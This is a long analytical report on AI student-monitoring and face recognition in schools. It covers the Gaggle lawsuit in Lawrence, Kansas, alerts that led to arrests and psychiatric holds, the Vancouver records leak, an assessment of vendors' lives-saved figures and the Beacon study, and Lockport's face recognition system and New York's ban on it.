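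The plaintiffs allege that the district never honored the promised exemption (Schneider, 2026, *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit*), but the district told the court in October 2025 that Gaggle no longer monitored journalism students (Lawrence Journal-World, *Lawrence school district ceases its use of student-monitoring software Gaggle*).

Students asked each other "Will this get Gaggled?" before sending an email or a class presentation. "There was always that fear," Torkzaban told the Post. These remarks are good evidence that students thought about the monitoring as they wrote, but weaker evidence of what they left out, because nobody can count the essays they decided not to write.

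The blocked messages are easier to document. In the fall of 2024 Suzana Kennedy, a former co-editor of The Budget, requested the district's report on flagged student material. More than a month later administrators told her that Gaggle had been blocking their replies and that they did not know why. A report full of flagged phrases would likely set off the same alerts again, though nobody has confirmed that this is what happened. Kennedy eventually got the records through a teacher, and the Post drew its figures from them.

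The plaintiffs' more serious claim about blocking is that Gaggle often intercepts messages in which students ask teachers, counselors or parents for mental health help. An administrator might still respond to the alert, but the student might think that the person they chose to tell had ignored the message. The published records do not show how often Gaggle intercepted such messages.

### What the district checked

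The board relied largely on expectations when it approved Gaggle on its consent agenda, a list of routine items that members pass in a single vote without discussion. Gordon-Ross, a software developer who strongly supported the purchase, had said Gaggle seemed to produce "fewer false hits" than the existing filter (Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district soon will have software that uses AI*). The district was still writing its procedures for handling alerts after it agreed to buy the software. By December, Gordon-Ross said the item should never have been on the consent agenda and that the board should have heard a presentation and asked questions.

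Afterward, the district counted alerts but did not test the software. Budington had asked for any audits of Gaggle's effectiveness or bias, any attempt to verify the company's marketing claims, and any investigation of reported bias. In September 2024 the district replied that it had no audits and no record of investigating bias. It said the only document that might count as validation was a summary of the number and categories of alerts. Such a summary can't show how many alerts were right, but the district did have that information, because its officials were marking alerts as nonissues during the same months.

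Gaggle told the district that it could not fully answer questions about effectiveness and bias without disclosing intellectual property. It offered news reports and a survey in which 95% of educators who used Gaggle said that it helped keep students safe. The survey measured customer satisfaction rather than effectiveness, and educators who regularly receive alarming messages will probably feel that the software is working.

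The board had a chance to reconsider Gaggle in July 2024, when the yearly subscription of $53,411 came up for renewal. It renewed the contract 6–1, about six weeks after the students' lawyers had sent a letter demanding that the district stop (The Budget (2025)). Member Carole Cadue-Blackwood, who had the item moved off the consent agenda, cast the only vote against it, out of concern for student artists. Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school board approves renewal of Gaggle software* (2024) reported that Shannon Kimball, a former board president, acknowledged a difficult rollout but thought staff had since corrected the problems. Lewis told the board that the software had saved lives. Such claims deserve weight because the staff who made them had seen the alerts, but the board could also have asked for the number of false alarms before it voted.

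### The lawsuit

The students filed their complaint in federal court on August 1, 2025, accusing the district of "drag-net searches and seizures" of all students' expression without any suspicion of wrongdoing, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district sued in federal court* (2025). They asked for damages and a permanent order against the use of Gaggle. They argue that removing art and scanning journalists' drafts interfered with speech protected by the First Amendment. They also argue that scanning a student's files is a search and removing them is a seizure under the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches and seizures.

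The Supreme Court has given schools considerable latitude to search students. In *New Jersey v. T.L.O.* (1985), it let school officials search a student without a warrant if they reasonably suspect a violation of the law or school rules. In *Vernonia School District v. Acton* (1995), it upheld random drug tests of student athletes without individual suspicion, partly because athletes choose to play and expect less privacy. Students in Lawrence did not choose Gaggle, and the district refused a parent's request to opt a son out.

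According to the plaintiffs, Lawrence High's principal, Quentin Rials, soon forbade The Budget to report on the lawsuit. They asked the court for an emergency order. Judge Kathryn Vratil refused in the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas' *Memorandum and Order* (2025), dated August 19, noting that the district had already lifted the ban and that nothing suggested it would return. She added that state law protected the newspaper's adviser from losing her job over the matter.

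The district denies violating anyone's rights. Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district acknowledges quiet switch from Gaggle in court documents* sets out its main arguments:

- Students have no reasonable expectation of privacy on platforms that the school owns.
- The flagged material could involve obscenity, threats or crime, which the First Amendment does not protect.
- The software only "temporarily quarantined" files, and students were free to use Microsoft 365 without monitoring.
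- The Children's Internet Protection Act permitted the monitoring and perhaps required it.

The privacy argument is the strongest, because under its written policy the district owns the accounts and may monitor all activity on them. The second argument is hard to reconcile with the district's finding that most alerts were nonissues, and four months is a long time for a quarantine described as temporary.

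The argument from federal law conflicts with the third argument. If the act required software like Gaggle, the district could not lawfully have offered every student an equivalent platform without it. Gordon-Ross had also said before the launch that the old content filter already complied with the act. Yet the deputy superintendent, Larry Englebrick, told the parent who wanted to opt out that the law left the district no choice, according to emails quoted in the Lawrence Journal-World's *Students allege continued unconstitutional AI digital monitoring*. The district may well be right that the law permits scanning, but the evidence suggests it chose Gaggle and could have let families refuse.

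### A new vendor and a fight over records

On October 27, 2025, the district asked the court to dismiss much of the case, partly because it had stopped using Gaggle, but did not mention that it had replaced Gaggle with similar software from ManagedMethods. The Lawrence press reported the switch within days. The new contract cost $14,700 a year, under the $20,000 threshold for a board vote, and saved about $38,700 a year (Lawrence Journal-World, *School district replaces Gaggle with new monitoring software without board vote*, 2025).

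Some of the saving may have come from giving up outside human review of alerts. The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence schools no longer using Gaggle* (2025) reports that ManagedMethods appears to have no human reviewers, only AI. A district team manages the alerts instead. That could be an improvement, since local staff know the students, but they may also have to read the false alarms that Gaggle's reviewers used to discard.

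Vratil ruled on the motion in April 2026. The school board and two Lawrence High administrators left the case, and graduates lost their claims for a court order because the district no longer monitors them. Vratil wrote that the defendants "have not ceased or altered their challenged behavior", according to The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence school district must answer record requests from plaintiffs*, so the First and Fourth Amendment claims against the district continue despite its change of vendor. The ruling did not decide whether the monitoring is constitutional.

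In the same decision, the students won their public records claim. In October 2025, editors of the two high school newspapers had requested the ManagedMethods contract, messages about choosing it and any evaluation of the vendors. These records could show whether anyone tested the new software before switching it on. Kansas law requires a response within three business days, but the district had only acknowledged the requests and produced nothing. It argued that the students could not use public records law to get around a pause in the exchange of evidence. Vratil found that the district had violated the law and gave it a few days to describe its searches, say when it would produce records and justify anything it withheld (Lawrence Journal-World, *Federal judge finds Lawrence school district violated open records law*, 2026). The student editors wrote that the district missed that deadline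 too, and the plaintiffs asked the judge to hold it in contempt (Tell and Morris, *How The Budget's records request led USD 497 to a federal court*, 2026).

Jeanice Swift, who succeeded Lewis as superintendent, testified that the district had delayed because of student privacy, the unusual breadth of the requests and uncertainty about the lawsuit. Those are reasonable concerns, but the law lets an agency redact private details or object that a request is too burdensome, and the district did not do so in time. In June Vratil ruled that the district had not acted in good faith and called its response "drawn out, hollow and perplexing", according to Lawrence Journal-World's *Federal judge orders Lawrence school district to pay attorney fees to students*. The district had to keep releasing records and report its progress weekly.

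In July the judge set the amount the district must pay for the students' legal fees and costs at $113,480 (Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district has to pay student plaintiffs $113,000 in attorney fees* (2026)). That is almost three years of the savings from changing vendors. As of September 30, 2026, the main case was still open, with a jury trial scheduled to start on January 4, 2027, and last eight to ten days.

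## Threat and suicide alerts: arrests, hospital holds and evidence of benefit

In Lawrence, a wrong alert often led to an awkward interview with an administrator. Elsewhere, Gaggle's alerts have led to a night in jail and to involuntary psychiatric examinations. School staff also credit the alerts with saving students' lives.

### An arrest in Tennessee

In August 2023, a 13-year-old girl at Fairview Middle School in Tennessee was chatting with friends through her school email account. They teased her about her tan and called her "Mexican", which she is not. When one of them asked about her plans for Thursday, she wrote, "on Thursday we kill all the Mexico's." Gaggle flagged her message, and police arrested her that morning.

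Lurye's account of what followed draws on the girl's mother, Lesley Mathis, and the parents' lawsuit against the school system. Officers interrogated and strip-searched the girl, who spent the night in a cell and could not talk to her parents until the next day. A court put her under house arrest for eight weeks, sent her to an alternative school for 20 days and required a psychological evaluation. Two years later, she was still terrified of running into one of the officers who had arrested her.

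Mathis called the remark "wrong" and "stupid", but blamed the technology for "picking up random words and not looking at context". Gaggle (2021) told three US senators that one reviewer reads the text around a flagged sentence, and that a second checks the full context before anyone contacts the school. If the company still worked that way in 2023, two people checked the context and approved the alert. They may have been right, since a school has good reason to talk to a student who writes such a thing even as a joke. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, blamed the school's response and wished that staff had treated the message as "a teachable moment, not a law enforcement moment".

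A zero-tolerance law that Tennessee passed in 2023 made that harder by requiring schools to tell the police immediately about any threat of mass violence against a school. The girl's message mentioned neither a school nor a weapon, so staff could have argued that the law did not apply, but an administrator who guessed wrong risked breaking the law or ignoring a real attacker. The district did not answer Lurye's questions, so its reasoning is not public. Under a law like this, a false alarm can go to the police before anyone asks the student what they meant. Software that scans every chat also finds far more remarks to report than teachers would overhear.

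The response to an alert can take only minutes. At a West Palm Beach arts school that was piloting Lightspeed Alert, two students typed something threatening about a teacher and then deleted it. Alexa Manganiotis, who learned of it while interviewing the teacher for the school newspaper, said "they were taken away like five minutes later." Responding that quickly is valuable if students mean a threat, but it leaves almost no time to find out whether they do.

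### Hospital holds in Florida

Polk County Schools, a Florida district of more than 100,000 students, has given the clearest figures on alerts that ended in psychiatric examination. Officers told the school board in public meetings that the district's safety program had received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years, leading to 72 involuntary hospitalizations. The account, published in August 2025, does not specify the years. The hospitalizations fell under the Baker Act, a state law that lets authorities require a mental health evaluation of anyone who poses a risk to themselves or others.

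About one alert in seven therefore ended in a hospital. But 500 alerts in four years is few for a district of Polk County's size. Lawrence, a much smaller district, received more than 1,200 in ten months. Polk County's safety program probably received only the most serious alerts, so the share of all alerts that ended in a hospital was likely much lower.

The 72 cases are better evidence of danger than a principal's opinion would be, because in each one someone with legal authority decided that the student needed an examination. They do not prove that all 72 students were in danger, since the examination is meant to determine that. Polk County would need to publish how many students the doctors released immediately, how many they admitted and how the students fared afterward before anyone could judge how many were in danger.

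A hold may save the life of a student who is about to attempt suicide, but it can also do damage. Sam Boyd, an attorney at the Southern Poverty Law Center, told Lurye that many children remember an involuntary examination as "a really traumatic and damaging experience" that does not help with their mental health care. Boyd's organization campaigns on the issue, and a tally of students' own accounts would be stronger evidence. Still, if a counselor and a parent could have reached the student in time, the hold added risk for little benefit.

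### Errors that "false alarm" hides

Officials in Lawrence sorted alerts by whether they were nonissues. That label covers both software mistakes and jokes that the software read correctly, and it leaves out harm adults cause when they respond to a correct alert. The table separates these cases.

| Outcome | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Misread text: the writing contained no threat or sign of distress | A student's essay about the importance of consent, flagged in Vancouver, Washington | Better software, or a reviewer who reads the whole document |
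| No danger: the words were alarming, but the writer did not mean them | The Tennessee girl's joke | A conversation with someone who knows the student before anyone calls the police |
| Harmful response: the danger was real, but the adults' reaction did harm | A self-harm alert in Durham, North Carolina, that led to a student's outing to an unsupportive family, according to an advocate | A plan for whom to tell, and what to tell them |

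More accurate software would reduce only the number of misread texts. It might make harmful responses more common, because staff who trust an alert have less reason to pause before acting. The categories also overlap, as in the case of the girl in Tennessee, who was no danger to anyone but was still harmed by the response.

A school's usual records can count a harmful response as a success. If a Polk County student really was suicidal and the hospital made things worse, the district would record a correct alert and a completed referral. A school could avoid this by answering three questions about every alert: whether the writing meant what the alert suggested, whether anyone was in danger, and how the student was doing a month later. A short conversation with the student or a parent would often answer the last question.

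### The Vancouver records

The public knows what sets off Gaggle's alerts in Vancouver, Washington, because the school district accidentally gave reporters access to sensitive student documents. *Why does my boyfriend hit me?* (Bryan and Lurye, 2025) reports that journalists from The Seattle Times and the Associated Press had asked Vancouver Public Schools what type of content the software flagged. The district sent them links to the screenshots that Gaggle saves with each alert, not realizing that the links had no password. Anyone with the links could read almost 3,500 sensitive documents with students' names on them.

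More than 1,000 of the documents that Gaggle flagged concerned suicide, and almost 800 concerned violent threats. Students had written about depression, addiction, eating disorders and bullying in poems, college essays and conversations with chatbots. One had typed "Why does my boyfriend hit me?" into a search engine. The reporters judged many of the alerts serious and many others false alarms, including a goofy chat between friends. They did not publish a count of each, so their reporting does not show what share of the alerts were serious.

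In the year to October 2024, about one in ten of Vancouver's students set off an alert, almost 2,200 in all. At the Vancouver School of Arts and Academics, about one in four did. The rate may be higher because students there are unhappier, but they probably also write more fiction and personal essays. One student at the school, Bryn Foster, had to go to the principal's office over a short story with a mildly violent scene.

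The documents were exposed whether or not the alerts were accurate. A correct alert about a suicide attempt produces a more sensitive file than a false alarm about a short story, so more accurate software would have made the leak worse.

Vancouver's schools apologized. Gaggle now requires an account login to open a screenshot after 72 hours, a change that it said was already under way. It keeps the links open until then because emergency contacts often read alerts on their phones late at night. That is a good reason to keep links open for emergencies, but Gaggle could require a login from the start for everything else. According to its *2025 Student Safety Report*, only 26,855 of the 482,203 incidents that it sent to districts in 2024–25, or about 6%, were emergencies.

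### Students reached in time

The best-documented success involves a crime rather than a suicide. Gaggle intercepted pornographic videos that a Michigan man had tried to email to an 11-year-old girl in New York's East Irondequoit district. The district told the police, whose four-month investigation found that he had been grooming several other children. Judging the benefit here takes little guesswork about what would have happened without the software, because it blocked the videos and the police found the man.

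Gaggle's letter to the senators also described a Friday evening when Chris Taylor, the principal of Keene High School, received an alert about a girl at risk of suicide. The student information system was down, so he raced to the school with the assistant principal and the police chief to find the family's phone number on paper. They reached the girl's mother, who got to her daughter just as the girl was about to attempt suicide. "Her mother had no idea how much she was struggling," Taylor said. The girl went to the hospital and was later doing much better.

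Gaggle chose that story, but staff with less reason to praise the company describe similar cases. A Vancouver counselor, who asked for anonymity for fear of retaliation, receives three or four alerts a month and said the district contacts parents immediately in about half the cases. Often the families had not known anything was wrong. The counselor called Gaggle "good for catching suicide and self-harm" but said students find ways around it once they know it flags them. In interviews for a RAND report summarized by K-12 Dive, school staff described students at imminent risk whom nobody had noticed before the alert.

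Some students use the monitoring to ask for help. In the Highline district near Seattle, a middle school student who may have been a trafficking victim wrote messages on a school account knowing that a staff member would read them. Former superintendent Susan Enfield called it "that student's way of asking for help."

These accounts make a strong case for having a counselor read the alerts, even when most are wrong. Police visits to students' homes are harder to justify. Gaggle says it asks the police for a wellness check only when a child's life appears to be in imminent danger and three attempts to reach the school's contacts have failed. Schools make their own rules for handling the alerts they receive. EFF says schools short of mental health staff often pass alerts to officers who aren't trained to handle them.

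The school district in Neosho, Missouri, uses GoGuardian Beacon, software that looks for signs of suicide and violence. According to The Pitch's *Some Missouri schools use AI, digital tools to prevent suicides*, the district averaged two student suicides a year before it adopted Beacon and had none in the four years after. GoGuardian credits Beacon for the drop. Tracy Clements, a counselor there, had been skeptical of the software and was surprised by which students it identified.

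If the true rate had stayed at two deaths a year, four years without a death would happen by chance only about once in 3,000 tries. But two a year was probably not the normal rate. At the national rate for people aged 12 to 24, two suicides a year would be expected among about 18,000 young people, and Neosho's schools have only a few thousand students. The district had probably suffered an unusual cluster of deaths, and such clusters usually end. Because districts often look for help during their worst years, the following years will tend to look better even if the help does nothing.

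### The 5,790 lives

Gaggle estimated that its urgent alerts saved 5,790 students' lives from 2018 to 2023, in an infographic titled *Navigating an Ongoing Mental Health Crisis in Students*. The company issued 98,611 urgent alerts in that period, including 43,579 about suicide or self-harm. The estimated number of lives saved equals about 6% of all urgent alerts, or 13% of those about suicide or self-harm.

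Yoegel (2017), in *Saving Students' Lives*, wrote that Gaggle's reviewers had started an informal count of lives saved the previous summer, and credited them with helping to prevent 122 suicides so far that school year. Railton (2021), in *Suicide & Self-Harm*, explained that Gaggle counts a life as saved if the district reported that it was or if the student's writing contained "a clear and definitive plan".

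A district's report deserves some weight because it is a judgment by people who were there. A written plan alone shows only that the student was at high risk, because many people who plan a suicide do not attempt it, and most teenagers who attempt it survive. Under this rule, Gaggle can count a saved life from a written plan without hearing back from the school.

In its 2021 letter, Gaggle cited federal data showing that just over 6,000 Americans aged 12 to 24 died by suicide each year before the pandemic. That age group has about 55 million people, so the rate is about 11 per 100,000. At that rate, about 570 of the 5.2 million students Gaggle monitored in 2020–21 would have died by suicide that year without monitoring. The real number was probably lower because the 5.2 million included young children. Gaggle counted 1,408 lives saved, more than twice the number of deaths it could have prevented,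 unless its students were far more likely to die by suicide than other young people.

The 5,790 is better understood as the number of students in serious danger whom Gaggle brought to a school's attention. If 5% of them would otherwise have died, the alerts prevented about 290 deaths in five years. The value of the software depends on the true percentage, which nobody knows.

Changes in the count from year to year are also poor evidence of whether the software has become better or worse. The count fell from 1,408 in 2020–21 to 1,088 in 2024–25, although Gaggle was monitoring more students by then. The number of urgent alerts depends partly on how much the company scans. In a case study by Gaggle, Denver's director of emergency management said that urgent alerts had tripled in three years, during which the district extended monitoring from email to students' online storage.

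GoGuardian similarly estimates on its Beacon page that the product has prevented physical harm to 18,623 students since March 2020. Testing either company's figure would require comparing monitored students with similar unmonitored ones.

### Does monitoring prevent suicide or violence?

No independent controlled study has shown that monitoring students' accounts prevents suicide. None has tested whether it prevents school violence either.

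In 2023, researchers at RAND, a nonprofit research organization, looked for evidence on monitoring students for suicide risk and interviewed school staff, parents and advocates. Their report, *Artificial Intelligence-Based Student Activity Monitoring for Suicide Risk*, found "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks, according to Bryan and Lurye. In an essay in Time, the researchers wrote that no studies had examined how many at-risk students the software misses, how the police respond or what happens to the students afterward. RAND warned of harm to vulnerable students but did not measure harm or benefit, so its report cannot show which is larger, though EFF cites RAND as showing that monitoring may do more harm than good.

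Benjamin Boudreaux, a co-author of the report, told Bryan and Lurye that "issuing more alerts is not actually going to improve suicide prevention" in schools without enough counselors. Vancouver's Gaggle contract, for example, costs $328,036 for three school years, about the price of one extra counselor. If each of the 2,200 students flagged in a year needs half an hour of a counselor's time, the alerts take 1,100 hours, most of a counselor's working year. One more counselor for some 22,000 students would not have found as many students in distress as Gaggle did, but a district that buys the software without adding staff has to take that time from other students.

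Alerts are of limited use without a good response, as Owasso, Oklahoma, shows. Its schools received close to 1,000 Gaggle alerts in 2023–24, including 168 for harassment. In 2024 Nex Benedict, a nonbinary student at Owasso High School, died by suicide after relentless bullying. Federal investigators later found that the district had responded with "deliberate indifference" to some families' reports of sexual harassment. In those cases families had already told the district, and more alerts would not have made staff act.

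Later research has mostly addressed other questions. *Association of Online Risk Factors With Subsequent Youth Suicide-Related Behaviors* (2021) used school data from the monitoring company Bark to link online warning signs, such as bullying, to later alerts about suicide. This suggests that the software can identify students at risk, but the outcome it measured was another alert from the same software, and the study did not test whether intervening helped. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (2025) examined the websites of 14 monitoring companies and noted that little research exists on whether such products work. Two of the 14 companies may contact the police at their own discretion.

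*A National Evaluation of GoGuardian Beacon and Youth Suicide Trends*, a 2025 preprint, comes closest to a controlled test. It used a difference-in-differences design, comparing how suicide rates changed from 2018 to 2022 in 65 counties with sustained Beacon use and in 1,236 others. The two groups had similar rates before the pandemic. In 2021–22 the Beacon counties' average rate was 26.4% lower, and the difference remained significant after adjustment for demographics and region.

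That is better evidence than a count of lives saved, because it measures deaths and has a comparison group. The researchers themselves say that it supports only limited conclusions about cause, and there are several reasons to doubt that Beacon produced the whole difference:

- Districts that bought Beacon may also have hired counselors or started other prevention programs at the same time.
- The study counts only counties that kept using Beacon. If districts that had a bad experience dropped it, the remaining counties would look better than average.
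- Schools that used Beacon may have taught only some of the young people in each county. If they taught half of them, a 26.4% drop across the county would require a drop of about 53% among the monitored students, which would be an extraordinary effect for any suicide prevention program.

GoGuardian has a financial interest in the result and may have done some of the work, since it wrote "We analyzed" in its announcement. In the same post, GoGuardian (2025) conceded that the researchers had drawn no causal conclusion. By September, the company was listing the study in a press release as part of Beacon's "proven track record of helping save lives".

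A stronger study is possible. Evaluators of a federal youth suicide prevention program, which trains teachers and others to recognize people at risk, matched 466 counties that had the training with 1,161 that had been similar in key ways before it began, according to NEJM Journal Watch. Such matching makes the comparison fairer, though it cannot rule out every hidden difference. Fredin-Knutzén, Hadlaczky and colleagues (2026), in *Reduction in suicides and suicide attempts following implementation of AI-based video surveillance*, used 16 years of records from Stockholm's metro and a control series, and found that suicidal acts fell with AI cameras on the platforms. Their result does not carry over to school accounts, because a platform alert gives staff the person's exact location, which a student's email often does not.

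The fairest design for schools would be for a vendor to switch on monitoring for new customers in random order and compare districts that start early with those still waiting. At the national suicide rate of about 11 per 100,000, the study would need roughly 2 million students in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting a 25% reduction, and more if districts differ widely. No single district is large enough, but Gaggle monitors about 6 million students. A study of suicide attempts that need hospital treatment could be much smaller because they are far more common than deaths.

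School shootings are much rarer than suicides, so even a study of that size could not show whether monitoring prevents shootings. Researchers could instead compare how many weapons staff find and how many serious fights occur in districts with and without monitoring.

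## Lockport, New York: face recognition and a state ban

In January 2020, the school district in Lockport, a city of 20,000 near Buffalo, switched on a system that looked for particular people as well as signs of danger. It compared every face that passed its cameras with photographs of people the district wanted to keep out. New York State halted it within a year, and in 2023 banned face recognition in every public and private school in the state.

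### How Lockport bought the system

In 2016 the district applied for $3.8 million from the Smart Schools Bond Act, a $2 billion state program that paid mainly for things like laptops and internet access but also allowed spending on security. According to the New York Civil Liberties Union's *Verified Petition* (2020), filed for two parents, the district held one public meeting about the plan, on a weekday afternoon in mid-August. *Facial recognition in Lockport schools* (Mackie, 2020) reported that the minutes record no public speakers.

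The district chose AEGIS, a system made by the Canadian company SN Technologies. Tony Olivo, the consultant who helped the district choose it, was also a paid consultant for SN Technologies, though he told Mackie that he earned no commission on the sale. The State Comptroller later found the purchase legal but not transparent enough, according to Governing's *Lockport Schools Facial Recognition Bid Was Legal*. Vendors had one day to bid on the hardware, and only SN Technologies did. The district replied that the purchase was in its best interests and that the auditors had found no financial irregularity. The state reimbursed the district $4.27 million.

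AEGIS ran on about 300 cameras in eight schools. The software turned the measurements of each face into a numerical template and compared it with templates of people on a "hot list". The list could include sex offenders, suspended staff, people barred by a court order and others the district believed to be a threat. A face match needed confirmation from two people and did not automatically alert the police. A gun alert went to the police after one person confirmed it, because the district wanted to save time in a shooting.

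A watch list can help with visitors, since no receptionist can memorize dozens of photographs. But Lockport's list could do little against the attacks that worried most parents, because the district had agreed to keep students off it. A state report later cited research that 70% of school shooters from 1980 to 2019 were current students, according to WBEN's *Lockport superintendent addresses state's ban on facial recognition software in schools*. Amelia Vance of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, suggested checking visitors' driver's licenses against sex offender registries instead. That would do the same job at the front desk but would miss anyone who came in by a side door.

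### What the vendor said about race

In February 2019 the district sent the state information from its vendor to show that the software was accurate. According to *Affidavit of Daniel Schwarz* (Schwarz, 2020), the district expected 124 of every 125 alerts to be correct for white men, 99 of 100 for Black men and 49 of 50 for women. Precision, the share of alerts that are correct, depends on how often people on the watch list appear, so no laboratory test of an algorithm could support these figures.

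That August, SN Technologies gave the district a summary of results from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that tests face recognition. The company then paid the accounting firm Freed Maxick to check the summary. Vice obtained the firm's report and hundreds of pages of emails. The table compares the figures in these documents with those from a separate NIST test that Mackie reported.

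| False matches, compared with white men | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|
| SN Technologies' summary | 2 times as many | 10 times as many |
| Freed Maxick's reading of the same NIST results | 4 times | 16 times |
| NIST test reported by Mackie | about 3 times | about 10 times |

The accountants checked only whether SN Technologies had copied NIST's figures correctly, and it had not. Patrick Grother, the NIST scientist who ran the tests, told Vice that NIST had never tested an algorithm matching the company's description, and that he had warned a lawyer for the district about this in 2019. If he was right, perhaps none of the rows describes the software that Lockport was using.

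After Vice published its article, KC Flynn, the chief executive of SN Technologies, replied that the company had "never lied or misled" the district. He said AEGIS was more than 99.9% accurate regardless of race or gender, and that Freed Maxick had verified this. According to Computing's *School facial recognition software misidentifies black women 16 times more often*, he also put the difference between the false-match rates for Black women and white men at 0.01%.

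Flynn's figures are consistent with the auditors' ratio. If the error rate for Black women is 16 times the rate for white men and the gap is 0.01 percentage points, the rates are about 1 in 9,400 and 1 in 150,000 comparisons. The software would be more than 99.9% accurate for both groups while making mistakes about Black women 16 times as often as about white men. But an audit of copied figures could not verify AEGIS's accuracy in Lockport.

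### Broom handles

In early 2020 an SN Technologies representative told school administrators that the company was training its gun detector to recognize broom handles so that it would stop mistaking them for guns. A month later the system was still raising false gun alerts.

Flynn said that construction at the high school had disturbed the cameras, that a person had to verify every alert, and that the district had told the company the gun detection was meeting expectations. Jim Shultz, one of the parents suing the state, said the police had promised to treat any notification as a live shooting. A single reviewer therefore had to catch a false alert, such as one set off by a broom, to prevent an armed response. The same arrangement later failed in Florida, where a clarinet was mistaken for a gun. Neither the district nor the police answered Vice's questions, so it is not known how many false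 gun alerts there were or whether the police ever responded to one.

### Why one threshold treats groups differently

Face recognition software gives each pair of photographs a similarity score and reports a match when the score reaches a threshold. Two strangers usually score low, but some algorithms give higher scores to strangers from certain groups and so falsely match them more often. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that this can happen when the training images include too few people from a group, and that it happens even with excellent photographs. The software can make these errors without any information about race, so the inspector general's defense of Omnilert in Maryland was too hasty.

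Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, reports how often one algorithm, at one fixed threshold, falsely matched good-quality photographs of different men aged 20 to 35. It did so in about 1 of 24,000 comparisons between two men born in Poland and about 1 of 1,550 between two men born in Ghana.

For most purposes, a person's chance of a false alarm is this rate multiplied by the number of similar people on the list (NIST, 2022). Suppose a school's list includes 50 young men from each country, and 100 others from each country pass a camera every day. False matches between men from different countries are rare enough to ignore.

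| | Born in Poland | Born in Ghana |
|---|---|---|
| False matches per comparison | 1 in 24,000 | 1 in 1,550 |
| Chance that one passerby sets off a false alarm | 0.2% | 3.2% |
| False alarms, 100 passersby a day | 1 every 5 days | 3 a day |

Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms for both groups but, as usual, would also cause more misses. A school can't easily set a separate threshold for each group, because the software usually has no way to determine which group the person in the picture belongs to.

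False alarms depend as much on who is on the list as on the algorithm. If 90 of the 100 listed men were from Ghana and 10 from Poland, the gap in false alarms would grow from about 15-fold to about 140-fold. Lockport's first draft policy, from 2018, would have put suspended students on the list. Black students were 12% of the district's enrollment in 2015–16 but more than a quarter of those suspended out of school, so even an algorithm with equal error rates would have flagged innocent Black students more often. Lockport dropped suspended students from the policy in 2019, after the state objected to its drafts.

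### What NIST finds now

In 2019, when Lockport was defending its software, NIST published a study of 189 algorithms. Many made 10 to 100 times as many false matches for some groups as for others, though some did not. Face recognition has improved a great deal since then. Grother now says a leading algorithm will find the right person essentially every time if the database has a reasonably recent photograph of them and the new picture is good enough.

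The gaps in false matches have been more persistent. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) describes searches of a database of about 350,000 adults. In its examples, West African women set off about 19 times as many false alarms as East European women, and East Asian women about 200 times as many. These ratios partly reflect the makeup of the database, which held over three times as many East Asian women as East European women, but fewer than half as many West African women. If false alarms rise in proportion to the number of similar faces, adjusting for this would lower the East Asian ratio to about 60 and raise the West African ratio to about 50. With another algorithm in the same test, no group had more than three times the East European women's rate.

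That range undercuts both the industry's strongest claim and the claim that every system is badly biased. Jake Parker of the Security Industry Association, a trade group, told Foss (2023), in *Amid moratorium, state issues report on use of biometrics in school settings*, that demographic error is "mostly a solved problem" and that the newest technologies show no difference between groups. The association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* makes a narrower and better claim, that NIST found no detectable differences in false positives for six suppliers. A school can buy an algorithm with fairly similar error rates across groups if it knows exactly which version it is getting, which Lockport never established.

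The software may also perform worse in a school than it did in these tests. NIST's database searches covered only adults, and Grother lists children and very poor images among the remaining sources of error. For *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, Cuellar (2025) degraded computer-generated faces to imitate poor police images. Blur and low resolution mainly made the software miss people, while false matches peaked near normal image quality. Errors were consistently more common for women and Black people, and most common for Black women. With a blurry hallway camera, the software's errors might therefore be mostly failures to recognize people on the list.

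Robert LiPuma, Lockport's technology director, said staff would easily catch and dismiss any false match. False matches are harder to catch than he suggested, because the software flags strangers who look like someone on the list. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine wrongful arrests in the United States linked to false face matches by March 2026. It also describes how staff at the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, acting on false matches, searched an 11-year-old girl.

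### The state's review of a system already in place

The state education department sat on the board that approved Lockport's funding. In June 2018, with installation under way, the department asked the district to wait and assess the risks to students' privacy. It rejected the first assessment that December, partly because the person who wrote it did not understand that images of students are personal information.

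On November 27, 2019, the department accepted the district's position that the system would create no student data, since no students were on the list. This reasoning was weak, because the software has to measure a student's face to find out that it isn't on the list. The superintendent also acknowledged two months later that the system kept data whenever it raised an alert, so it would keep data on any student it misidentified as a sex offender.

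The accountants' report on the racial error rates was dated October 30, four weeks before the department's letter, but the district did not send it to the department until February 14, 2020, six weeks after switching the system on. Schwarz, a technologist at the NYCLU, found no sign in the released records that the department had analyzed the software itself, and the district produced no research on whether it worked.

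Shultz and another parent, Renee Cheatham, sued the department in June 2020 to overturn its decision, but the legislature made the suit unnecessary. Assemblymember Monica Wallace, who wrote in *Comptroller Report Confirms Need for Regulating Facial Recognition Technology in Schools* that she had learned of the purchase in spring 2018, sponsored a moratorium that the governor signed on December 22, 2020. It barred schools from buying or using nearly all biometric technology, which identifies people by physical traits such as faces or fingerprints, until at least July 2022. It also required the state's technology office to issue a report before the education commissioner could allow any of it.

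In *Shultz v New York State Educ. Dept* (2021), a judge of the New York Supreme Court in Albany County dismissed the parents' case because the new law had given them what they wanted. The court did not decide whether scanning a student's face creates student data.

In August 2023, the technology office reported that safety concerns could justify using face recognition to screen visitors. The drawbacks it listed were the risk of data breaches, the effect of constant surveillance on students' mental health and the school climate, the cost of cybersecurity, and false matches that affect some groups more than others. It considered fingerprint systems less risky because they are harder to use without a person's knowledge.

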